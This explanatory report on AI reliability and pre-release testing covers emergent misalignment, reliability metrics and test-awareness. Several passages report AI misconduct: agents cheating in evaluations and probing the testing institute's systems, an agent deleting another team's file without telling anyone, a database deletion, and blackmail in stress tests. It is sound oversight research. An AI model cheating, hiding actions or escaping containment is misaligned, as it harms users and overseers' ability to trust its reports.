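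A language model assigns a probability to each token that might come next, and the software running it chooses one. The choice is usually random, weighted by those probabilities, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. At temperature zero, the software should always choose the most likely token. At higher temperatures it sometimes chooses another, and one different word can change everything that follows. For example, a programming agent that first identifies the wrong file as the source of a bug may go on to rewrite that file.

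Some of this variation can remain even when customers set the temperature to zero, which in theory should remove it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that an agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the same programming tasks across ten runs at temperature zero. A developer who tested the agent once before an update and once after could easily mistake that difference for progress.

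Some of the remaining variation comes from the hardware. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which a chip adds them can slightly change the total, and that order can depend on how many other requests the chip is handling. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), these differences hardly affect a token whose probability is close to 0 or 1, but they matter when the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. At temperature zero, a tiny change can alter which token the model picks only if the top two are almost tied, but a long answer has many points where a near-tie can occur.

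*ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that results still varied when the software always chose the most likely token. In systems that search through several partial solutions, unreliable scoring of those solutions added to the variation.

### Wording and context

Models can also respond differently when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from two tests of factual knowledge and two of mathematics, and gave them to 13 models at temperature zero. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points. But in the worst case, the result on the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings for 23% of questions.

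Average scores hide most of this variation because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. On one factual test, rewording the questions lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by only 2.3 points (taking the most common result for each question) but changed the mark on 22% of the questions. GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on school mathematics problems in their original wording and averaged 89.7% across the different versions.

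Some of these changes may be due to flawed rewording. People who checked about 1,250 pairs of questions agreed that the two versions meant the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the test, so a few pairs probably differed in meaning. The models in the study are also well behind the current frontier.

Newer models were steadier in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which studied how often models put one subject's protection first when making decisions. Rewording 262 prompts caused no statistically reliable shift in that rate in any of the four models tested. However, the study compared overall rates, so opposite changes on individual prompts could have cancelled out.

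A model's accuracy can also depend on the material around a question. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models tasks made up of simple steps, then doubled the number of steps. In all four experiments, the models did the same first steps less accurately in the longer task. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists that the models had to read. A tester who checks a skill in a short exercise may therefore overestimate how well the model will use it in the middle of a long document.

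### Uneven skill

Models' abilities are uneven, and they can fail at surprisingly basic tasks. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) found that GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, could not tell whether the string 11000 contains an odd or even number of 1s, or whether a short row of brackets was balanced.

Later models may well get both right, but customers would still want to know where mistakes begin. If a calculator got 99% of sums right, for example, its owner would want to know whether the other 1% all had more than 20 digits. Sato proposes measuring a "zero-error horizon", the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes.

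A model's skill may be uneven because training rewards it for doing well on typical cases. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes small networks that researchers trained on a task with a hidden intermediate step. The networks learned the parts of that step that the task needed and neglected the rest. Their average error was less than a thirtieth of the researchers' threshold for success, but on specially constructed inputs their probabilities were wrong by up to 26 percentage points. They tended to misjudge the intermediate step near the boundaries between categories. This accounts for only some of the networks' failures, and nobody has shown that it explains those of frontier models.

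People often can't see these gaps in advance. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar.

### Small errors over many steps

The arithmetic of the ten-part question also applies to an agent that has to get every step right. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them, its chance of completing t steps is

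p^t

If an agent has a 99% chance of success at each step, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. It is more likely than not to fail by step 69.

By the same formula, small improvements in per-step reliability matter a great deal. At 99.9% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 90%, and failure becomes more likely than success only at 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain how progress that looks slow on short tests can produce rapid growth in the length of tasks that models complete.

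Error correction has a similar effect. Here is how various kinds of correction would change the original example of 99% success per step:

| Correction | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| A check finds and repairs half of all errors | 61% |
| A check finds and repairs nine errors in ten | 90% |
| The agent makes three independent attempts at each step and takes the majority answer | 97% |

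Real agents don't have a constant error rate. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came up. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 steps its chance of having made no mistakes was below 50%. Part of the reason was that errors led to more errors, since a model made more mistakes later when the researchers inserted mistakes into the record of its earlier answers.

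Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering did not. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps of this exercise in a single turn, compared with 432 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (both models are from 2025).

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) presents a more systematic form of correction, in which a model answers each small step repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead. If the votes are independent and there is only one wrong answer, the chance that the wrong answer wins is

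1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

For a model that is right 90% of the time, a lead of eight votes reduces the error rate to one in 43 million. It could then complete a million steps with a 98% chance of no errors, using about ten votes per step.

Voting makes errors more common, however, if the model is usually wrong. If each vote has a 40% chance of being correct, the same rule picks the wrong answer 96% of the time. Voting also requires small steps with answers that software can compare, so it works better for puzzles than for negotiations.

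It is still unclear whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. Ord (2025) suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute the task would take a person, which would make an agent's 80% time horizon about a third of its 50% horizon. Zhao quotes a later paper in which Ord concluded instead that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

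Zhao replies that the time-horizon curves can't settle this because they combine easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of an agent's tasks carry a 5% risk of failure at every step and the other half a 0.1% risk. On average, 2.6% of runs fail at the first step. By step 100, nearly all the runs on hard tasks have already failed, so only about 0.13% of the remaining runs fail at the next step. The failure rate seems to have fallen twentyfold, although the risk never changed within any task. People supervising an agent need to know whether the risk falls within a task, because that affects whether they can safely relax after the first hour.

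### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Average scores show little about these problems, so some researchers measure reliability separately. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) proposes twelve measures in four groups, based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The six researchers, all at Princeton, include Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI is a "normal" technology.

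- Consistency covers whether repeated runs produce the same outcome, similar actions in a similar order, and similar costs.
- Robustness is how well accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change, or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results, both overall and from task to task.
- Safety depends on how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the consequences are.

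If an agent completes a task in a fraction p of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Over five runs, five successes give a score of 1, four give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Five failures also give a score of 1, because an agent that always fails is consistent. A high score is therefore useful only alongside the agent's accuracy.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model did every task five times. The researchers then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, simulated faults and altered data formats.

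Accuracy rose steadily over those two years. Overall reliability, which averages the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which tasks they would fail. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

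GPT-5.5, one of the latest models in the study, completed 79.5% of the tasks on τ-bench and scored 0.89 for reliability, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model. On GAIA, its accuracy was 62.8% and its reliability score was 0.79, lowered mainly by a consistency score of 0.61.

The summary scores can also hide problems. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 for safety on τ-bench, but the detailed results in Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* show that it broke a rule in 6.4% of cases, or about one in 16. The violations had an average severity of 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. Multiplying 6.4% by 0.6 gives a risk of 0.04, and subtracting that from 1 gives the score of 0.96. An airline might not want an agent that breaks a rule in one case out of 16, even if its safety score is high.

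The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how the researchers built the index. Many models were already close to the maximum for coping with tool faults and changed formats, so those scores had little room to rise. A point of reliability also may not be worth the same as a point of accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested models on only two benchmarks, with one set of software for each, and relied on a language model to judge safety. But the low consistency is visible in the repeated runs, so it doesn't depend on the index.

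Poor reliability matters most when nobody checks an agent's work before it takes effect. In one reported case, an assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

In a comment to NIST, researchers at Princeton University argued that benchmarks focus almost exclusively on accuracy and offered their framework for measuring other aspects of performance. A government institute could adopt much of it cheaply by running its existing tests several times and publishing how much the results vary.

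### How narrow training can change behaviour broadly

The variation described so far occurs in a model whose weights stay the same. Customers and developers also change the weights by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Sometimes this alters behaviour unrelated to the examples.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The examples didn't mention violence or power. Afterwards, the model sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world in reply to unrelated questions. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment". A copy they trained on secure code showed no such effect.

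Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that how often the model gave misaligned replies depended on the questions. The rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions that they had registered in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how common the behaviour was, though it is still alarming for a model that had only learned to write bad code.

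Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then tried 12 open-weight models. They trained each model twice on insecure code, with different random starting points, and compared both versions with a copy trained on secure code. In one test, the models had to complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while a copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

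Of the 12 models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) became misaligned both times. Three others did so once. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in all four models it tested, which were also large (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B). Small models may therefore be a poor guide to what fine-tuning will do to a frontier model.

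The misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven training runs that produced it, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid it by stopping early and still keep at least 90% of the programming skill. A developer has to test for misalignment during training to know when to stop, and few people would think to do that while teaching a model to write code.

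Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. The training had strengthened certain patterns of internal activity, including one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in an ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in a misaligned model helped to restore good behaviour. On this account, the bad examples teach the model to imitate a bad character, and it continues to do so when it answers questions on other subjects.

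*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar patterns in four open-weight models. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text associated with these patterns, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that fine-tuned models behaved worse on prompts that were more similar to the fine-tuning examples, and they reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from those examples. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the correlation between distance and "evilness" averaged −0.73. Rewriting the same content in another format, for instance by turning medical advice into code, reduced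 the effect by 52.5% on average.

The two explanations may be compatible. The OpenAI experiment shows that strengthening one internal pattern is enough to cause misalignment, but not that the model's whole character has changed. Li and colleagues show where bad behaviour is most likely to appear. Their correlation is useful because developers can calculate the distances before training. However, it compares averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so forecasts for single prompts would be less accurate.

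It is also uncertain how easily developers can repair the damage. In the OpenAI study, about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that came from insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bad financial advice, and 40 examples of good advice then seemed to cure it. The model even stayed aligned when they gave it bad advice again. Then they noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, bad advice could misalign the model again. They tested only one base model, with 14 billion weights, but a developer could easily make the same mistake.

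An institute's test results therefore apply to the version it tested. If a bank fine-tunes a model on its own records, somebody needs to test the new version, including on questions unrelated to banking.

### Erratic failures and wrong goals

An agent that does something harmful may have made a random mistake, or it may be reliably pursuing something its developers didn't intend. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much each contributes to models' errors. They gave a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided its average error into two parts:

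error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Suppose an agent owes £100. If it always pays £90, its bias is £10 and its variance is zero. If it pays £90 half the time and £110 the other half, its average payment is correct and all of its error comes from variance. The mean squared error is the same in both cases. The researchers call the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0% for the first agent and 100% for the second.

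Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variation between attempts. Because hard questions take longer, the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question, and the long attempts were still more erratic.

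Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make more erratic ones on the hardest questions, although that second trend was noisy. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance, as theory predicts, but not the bias.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence for this is rather indirect, because a model can have a high bias without pursuing a goal, for example by always picking the same wrong answer in a chemistry test. The researchers also believe that their tasks involved no serious mismatch between what developers wanted and what they rewarded. They warn that where such a mismatch exists, bias could come to dominate as models improve.

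The measure can also make a consistent problem look erratic if it occurs only some of the time. Suppose an agent follows its instructions in 80% of runs and copies itself to another computer in the remaining 20%. If a tester scores each failure 1 and each success 0, the average error is 0.2, the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.16. The error is therefore 80% "incoherent", although every failure is identical. The same problem arises with the fine-tuned GPT-4o that gave malicious answers 20% of the time, since chance affected when it misbehaved but the misbehaviour had a common theme. Random slips are also unlikely to produce the series of steps needed to evade containment, as agents did in the incidents Moody recounts.

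The distinction matters to a government because each kind of failure needs a different test. If failures are erratic, an institute can estimate their rate by running ordinary tasks many times. Developers can then reduce the rate with checks, votes and spending limits.

If a model consistently pursues a wrong goal in certain situations, one run of the right scenario could be enough to reveal it, even if a million runs of other tasks reveal nothing. Testers would have to construct situations in which the suspected goal conflicts with the instructions, such as one where cheating is the easiest way to pass. They would also want to examine what the developer rewarded during training. Taking a majority vote among copies of the model wouldn't help, because they would tend to vote the same way.

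Running many copies of a model also affects how bad a failure can get. If 1,000 copies each have an independent 1% chance of failing today, about ten will fail, and an operator can probably cope. If all 1,000 respond to the same news report by pursuing the same wrong goal, they will all fail at once.

An institute can look for both kinds of failure in the same repeated runs if it records what the agent did each time as well as whether it passed. Six different mistakes in 30 runs would suggest an unreliable agent. If the agent took the same forbidden action six times, testers should find out what it gained.

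## How well tests before release predict behaviour in use

An institute that runs a test 30 times and records what the agent does each time will learn a good deal about how the agent behaves in that test. But a bank that buys the model wants to know how it will behave when the bank uses it. How well the test predicts this depends partly on decisions testers make before they have access to the model.

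### From a risk to a report

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model would help an inexperienced criminal break into a clinic's computer network. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AISI's account of its methods in its first year, describes the steps its staff would follow.

Testers start with a risk model, which sets out how an ability could lead to harm: who the attacker is, what help the attacker needs, and what currently gets in the way. If the risk model is wrong, even an accurate test can measure the wrong thing, such as programming skill when the criminal's real difficulty is persuading a receptionist to open an attachment. The institute also found that performance varied greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others.

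Testers then build the tasks. A common format is "capture the flag", in which an agent has to find a string of characters hidden on a computer system. The testers can't let the agent attack a real clinic, so they use a simulated network, which can make an attack look easier or harder than it would be in reality. The simulation may be easier to attack if nobody is watching for intruders, or harder if it has no forgotten accounts to exploit.

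The next step is elicitation, for which the testers ask the developer for a "helpful-only" version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. If they tune their prompts on the tasks used for the final score, they will overestimate what the model can do, so the institute keeps two separate sets of tasks. Removing safeguards is the right way to find out what a model can do, but the public gets the model with its safeguards on. In a 2026 exercise, for example, UK AISI switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the results did not show what an ordinary customer could do.

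Scoring is easy if the agent either finds the flag or doesn't. For open-ended answers, the institute uses another model to mark them against a rubric written by experts, and checks its marks against those of human experts. Small marking errors matter a lot when correct answers are rare. Suppose a model answers correctly 2% of the time, and the marker passes every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. The reported success rate will be 6.9%, and about 70% of the answers counted as successes will be wrong.

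A model's success rate of 40% is alarming if experts manage 30%, but much less so if students with a search engine manage 60%. The institute therefore compares models with people. The result depends on how skilled the people were, how long they had, whether they could use the internet, and whether they had a reason to try hard, since bored participants make a model look more capable than it is.

The institute reports to the developer, often under time pressure. In its first year it was piloting tiered tests, starting with a light, automated round that takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. Surprising results are examined more closely, and the most serious cases get several weeks of work by outside experts. This saves time, but the later rounds cover only what the first round flags. If the light round catches 70% of dangerous abilities and the later rounds confirm 90% of those,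 the process catches 63%. Experts also usually try each scenario only once, so they can miss behaviour that varies from run to run.

The institute writes its methods and a draft report before it gets access to the model, to avoid rushed decisions and to make it harder for anyone to choose a convenient analysis after seeing the results. But the developer may still be changing the model during the test. The institute has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model, but admits that nobody knows how to define "sufficiently similar".

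### Scores rise with computing time

Of all these steps, elicitation has the best measurements of how far a test can mislead. Testers usually limit the number of tokens an agent can use on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents solved about 8% of the tasks in its cyber suite only when the limit reached 10 million tokens or more. Raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the 80% time horizon of the best models from about two hours to about 14. (The second figure is rough, because it is longer than any task the institute had described in that suite.)

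AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. To illustrate the danger of testing with too low a limit, the institute describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. There are about 4.6 doublings between those limits, so each one adds about 5.4 points. A test that stopped at 2 million tokens would find only a sixth of the success rate reached at 50 million.

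An attacker needs to succeed only once. Over five independent attempts, a 5% chance of success per attempt becomes a 23% chance of succeeding at least once, and a 30% chance becomes 83%.

An attacker wouldn't need to be rich, either. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the institute paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive one. At that average price, a government could give a model five attempts at each of 71 tasks for about $3,550. The staff who design the tasks and read the results would cost far more.

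A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and the model may be able to do much more. On the simulated networks described earlier, AISI found that raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau.

A low limit also distorts comparisons between models. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's. The limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, where newer models have the most to gain. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with a limit of 2.5 million. For example, if the horizon seemed to double every 4.7 months at the lower limit, it would double about every 2.9 months at the higher one.

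More computing time doesn't help on every task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks. They found large gains in hacking and advanced mathematics, but on a test of medical conversations every model stopped improving within the usual limit. AISI suggests that extra time is most useful when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see whether it crashes.

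Some of these gains depend on help that a real user might not have. In half of their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right and let it try again up to 999 times. A hacker gets similar feedback by seeing whether an attack worked, but a patient asking about a rash does not. The lower bound holds for someone with the same feedback and tools as the tester, but it may overstate what other users can achieve. It also doesn't hold if the agent passed without having the skill.

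### Agents that cheat

In July 2026 the UK institute, AISI, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The paper defined cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, and nobody had prompted the models to cheat. A language model read the record of each run and flagged any attempt to cheat.

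All five frontier models in the study cheated in some runs. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs per model:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and 5% to 10% for Mythos Preview. The rates for those two models probably do differ, but the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. The institute found no clear relationship between cheating and capability, and suspects the details of each model's training matter more.

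These are rates of attempted cheating, and the monitor may have missed some. Staff also read the records by hand before the institute publishes any capability score. As far as they know, no successful cheating has inflated a published result, but they can't rule out cheating that nobody noticed.

Asking the models whether they had cheated was not a reliable check. They did not consistently admit to trying, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They may sometimes have misunderstood the rules. Reading their written reasoning wasn't enough either. It often didn't mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

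In a more serious case, testers had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it attempted to get into the institute's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked "real people and organizations" in a different evaluation.

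The American testers have the same problem. CAISI, then the US centre's name, built a tool to search the records of its past evaluations for cheating. In one form, which NIST calls "solution contamination", an agent solves a task using information the testers never meant it to have. Staff confirmed each case of successful cheating the centre reported, but this tool too may have missed others.

Cheating on a test can make a model look more capable than it is, which testers can correct by discarding those runs. Cheating is also evidence of how the model behaves when it is stuck, and it may well behave the same way when working for a customer. For example, an agent that can't fix a program might alter the test that the program has to pass.

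In December 2026, the testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures cheating on ordinary tasks rather than in hacking exercises. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

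OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Differences between models with similar scores are much less certain. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Each score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so an agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, the same as an agent that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. A customer could avoid the first agent's cheating by not giving it that kind of task, but could not avoid the second agent's cheating this way.

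Gray Swan says it funds these public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, although it also sells private evaluations to developers.

The two studies measured cheating in different ways, so their figures of 12.6% and 0.8%, a few months apart, don't establish that OpenAI reduced cheating, though it may have made real progress. The institute counted attempts in hacking exercises that it had designed to measure skill. Gray Swan wrote its scenarios to measure cheating, and its definition includes reaching a goal in a way that defeats the purpose.

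The rate of cheating also depends on how many tasks offer a shortcut. Suppose an agent takes half the shortcuts it finds. If one task in ten offers one, it will cheat in 5% of runs, but if every task does, it will cheat in 50%. An average of the two studies' rates therefore would not match the rate on any set of tasks in use. To measure progress, one of the testers would have to run old and new models on the same tasks with the same monitor.

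### When a model recognises the test

Bengio and colleagues found that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. This can badly distort test results.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction f of real uses. In tests, it recognises what is going on in a fraction r of runs and behaves perfectly in all of those. Testers will then observe a failure rate of

(1 − r)·f

If r is 90% and the testers see one failure in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate, f, is one in 100. If r is 100%, they will see no failures, whatever f is and however many times they run the test. Nobody knows r for a given model. Testers can look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but the cheating study shows how much that reasoning can leave out.

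A model that recognises a test can also behave worse in it than it would in use. An agent that takes a simulated network for a game might attack it more readily than it would attack a real company's network. Testers therefore can't correct for this by multiplying every failure rate by a safety factor.

AISI warned in its first year that someone might in future manipulate a system to fail particular ability tests. A low score would then be poor evidence of what the system could do.

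Testers can partly check whether an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test by running the same task in several versions, from an obvious test to a close imitation of ordinary work. If the agent misbehaves more as the task becomes more realistic, testers have good reason to expect worse behaviour in real use. If the rate of misbehaviour stays level, that is mildly reassuring, though the agent may still recognise the most realistic version as a test.

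Tests designed to provoke bad behaviour may rely on situations that would never occur in use. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* discusses an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers put models in a position where blackmail could save them from being replaced. Lynch, one of the researchers, explained that they had removed alternatives until the harmful action was the best way to reach the goal, although a model could always have accepted being replaced. A colleague, Evan Hubinger, stressed that the result came from stress-testing and doesn't represent normal use. Such an experiment can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but not how often a customer would see it, because that depends on how often the alternatives are missing in real use.

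### Estimating rare failures from small samples

Even a realistic test covers very few requests compared with the billions that models answer every day. The 3/n rule, which limits what a test with no failures can prove, does not distinguish comfortable passes from near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses this difference.

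A request's elicitation probability is the chance that the model responds to it with a given harmful behaviour. A model might refuse nearly every time someone asks how to make a poison, but still answer once in 10,000 tries. For a specific harmful answer, researchers can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, without waiting for the answer to appear.

Most of the risk usually comes from the few most dangerous requests, and those get worse in a regular way as the number of requests grows. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds, then for large n

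−ln Q(n) = A·n^(−k)

where A and k are constants. Jones and colleagues estimate them by fitting a straight line (after taking logarithms twice) to the ten highest probabilities in the test. They then extend the line to a much larger n.

The rule is easier to follow with powers of ten. Suppose the threshold for the most dangerous request in 100 is one in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and the threshold for the most dangerous in 1,000 is one in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast assumes that it will shrink by another third with every further tenfold increase:

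| Requests | Forecast for the most dangerous request |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

A tester who tried each of 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But the forecast is that among 100,000 requests, somebody would probably find one that makes the model misbehave about once in 60 tries.

Small risks also add up. If a million people each make a request with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets one.

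Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, forecasts were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the results instead of concentrating on the worst, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

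Those numbers are encouraging for such a hard problem, but some forecasts were far off. Most were within a factor of ten, but the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50. A forecast based on ten requests can change a lot if the test happens to include or miss one unusually dangerous request.

The researchers also tried to forecast how likely the model itself was to make bad choices. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for an assistant, covering fields such as sales and medicine, and asked the model questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average. But the questions were multiple-choice, and an agent with real tools may behave differently.

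The main assumption is that test requests and real requests come from the same source. This is reasonable for a developer that samples last month's customer requests to forecast next month's. It is much weaker for criminals who adapt their requests after each refusal, and it fails completely for a model that recognises tests. Jones and colleagues also checked forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the test. Forecasting from 1,000 requests to a billion would be a millionfold increase, 1,000 times larger than any they checked.

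The method suits developers better than institutes because developers have the records of real requests and the token probabilities. An outside tester without those probabilities can sample many answers to each request, which is more realistic but expensive. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and correctly forecast three times out of four whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

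### Comparing tests with real use

All of these methods rely on assumptions about how a test relates to use. The most direct way to check those assumptions is to compare a model's test results with its behaviour after release. Hospitals did this for Epic's sepsis tool and found that it missed two-thirds of cases.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an evaluator's catalogue, provides some of the data needed to compare tests with use. It includes 25 incidents in which an agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked closely. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. However, 18 of the incidents came from the evaluator's own tests, and a list of incidents does not include the total number of sessions, so it cannot show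 how often such incidents happen.

In a better study, an institute would publish a forecast before release for the exact version that the developer was about to sell, for example that it would break a user's explicit instructions in 0.5% to 2% of long programming sessions. After release, the developer would run the institute's monitor on a random sample of real sessions and report the count, so the institute wouldn't need to read any customer's messages. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of 10,000 sessions would usually give an estimate between 0.8% and 1.2%, which is precise enough to check the forecast. Using the same monitor before and after release would help, because it would tend to miss the same kinds of misbehaviour both times.

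After 10 or 20 models, the institute would know whether its tests predict behaviour in use. The tests could be useful even if they got the rate of misbehaviour wrong. If every model misbehaved three times as often in use as in tests, the institute could multiply the test rate by three. If the models that did worst in tests also did worst in use, buyers could rely on the ranking. But if test results had no relationship to behaviour in use, a good score would be no reason to trust a model.

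Researchers could check forecasts of common, mild failures, such as ignoring an instruction or hiding a mistake, against how models behave in use. They can't wait for enough catastrophes to check forecasts of those, so they would have to study milder behaviour that might come first, such as an agent trying to get access it doesn't need. Forecasts of misuse are even harder to check, because a developer can count how often its model answers a dangerous question but usually can't see what the person did next.

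According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the UK institute already tests models before and after release and passes its findings to developers. Repeating a test after release is a good way to find out whether a model has changed, but it can't reveal how customers' agents behave when nobody is testing them. The records that could reveal this are on the developers' computers.

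## The July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute keeps records of what agents do in its own tests, but in July 2026 it had no monitor designed to check them during a test. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system. Agents meant to attack a simulated network had been acting against real people on the internet since 25 July.

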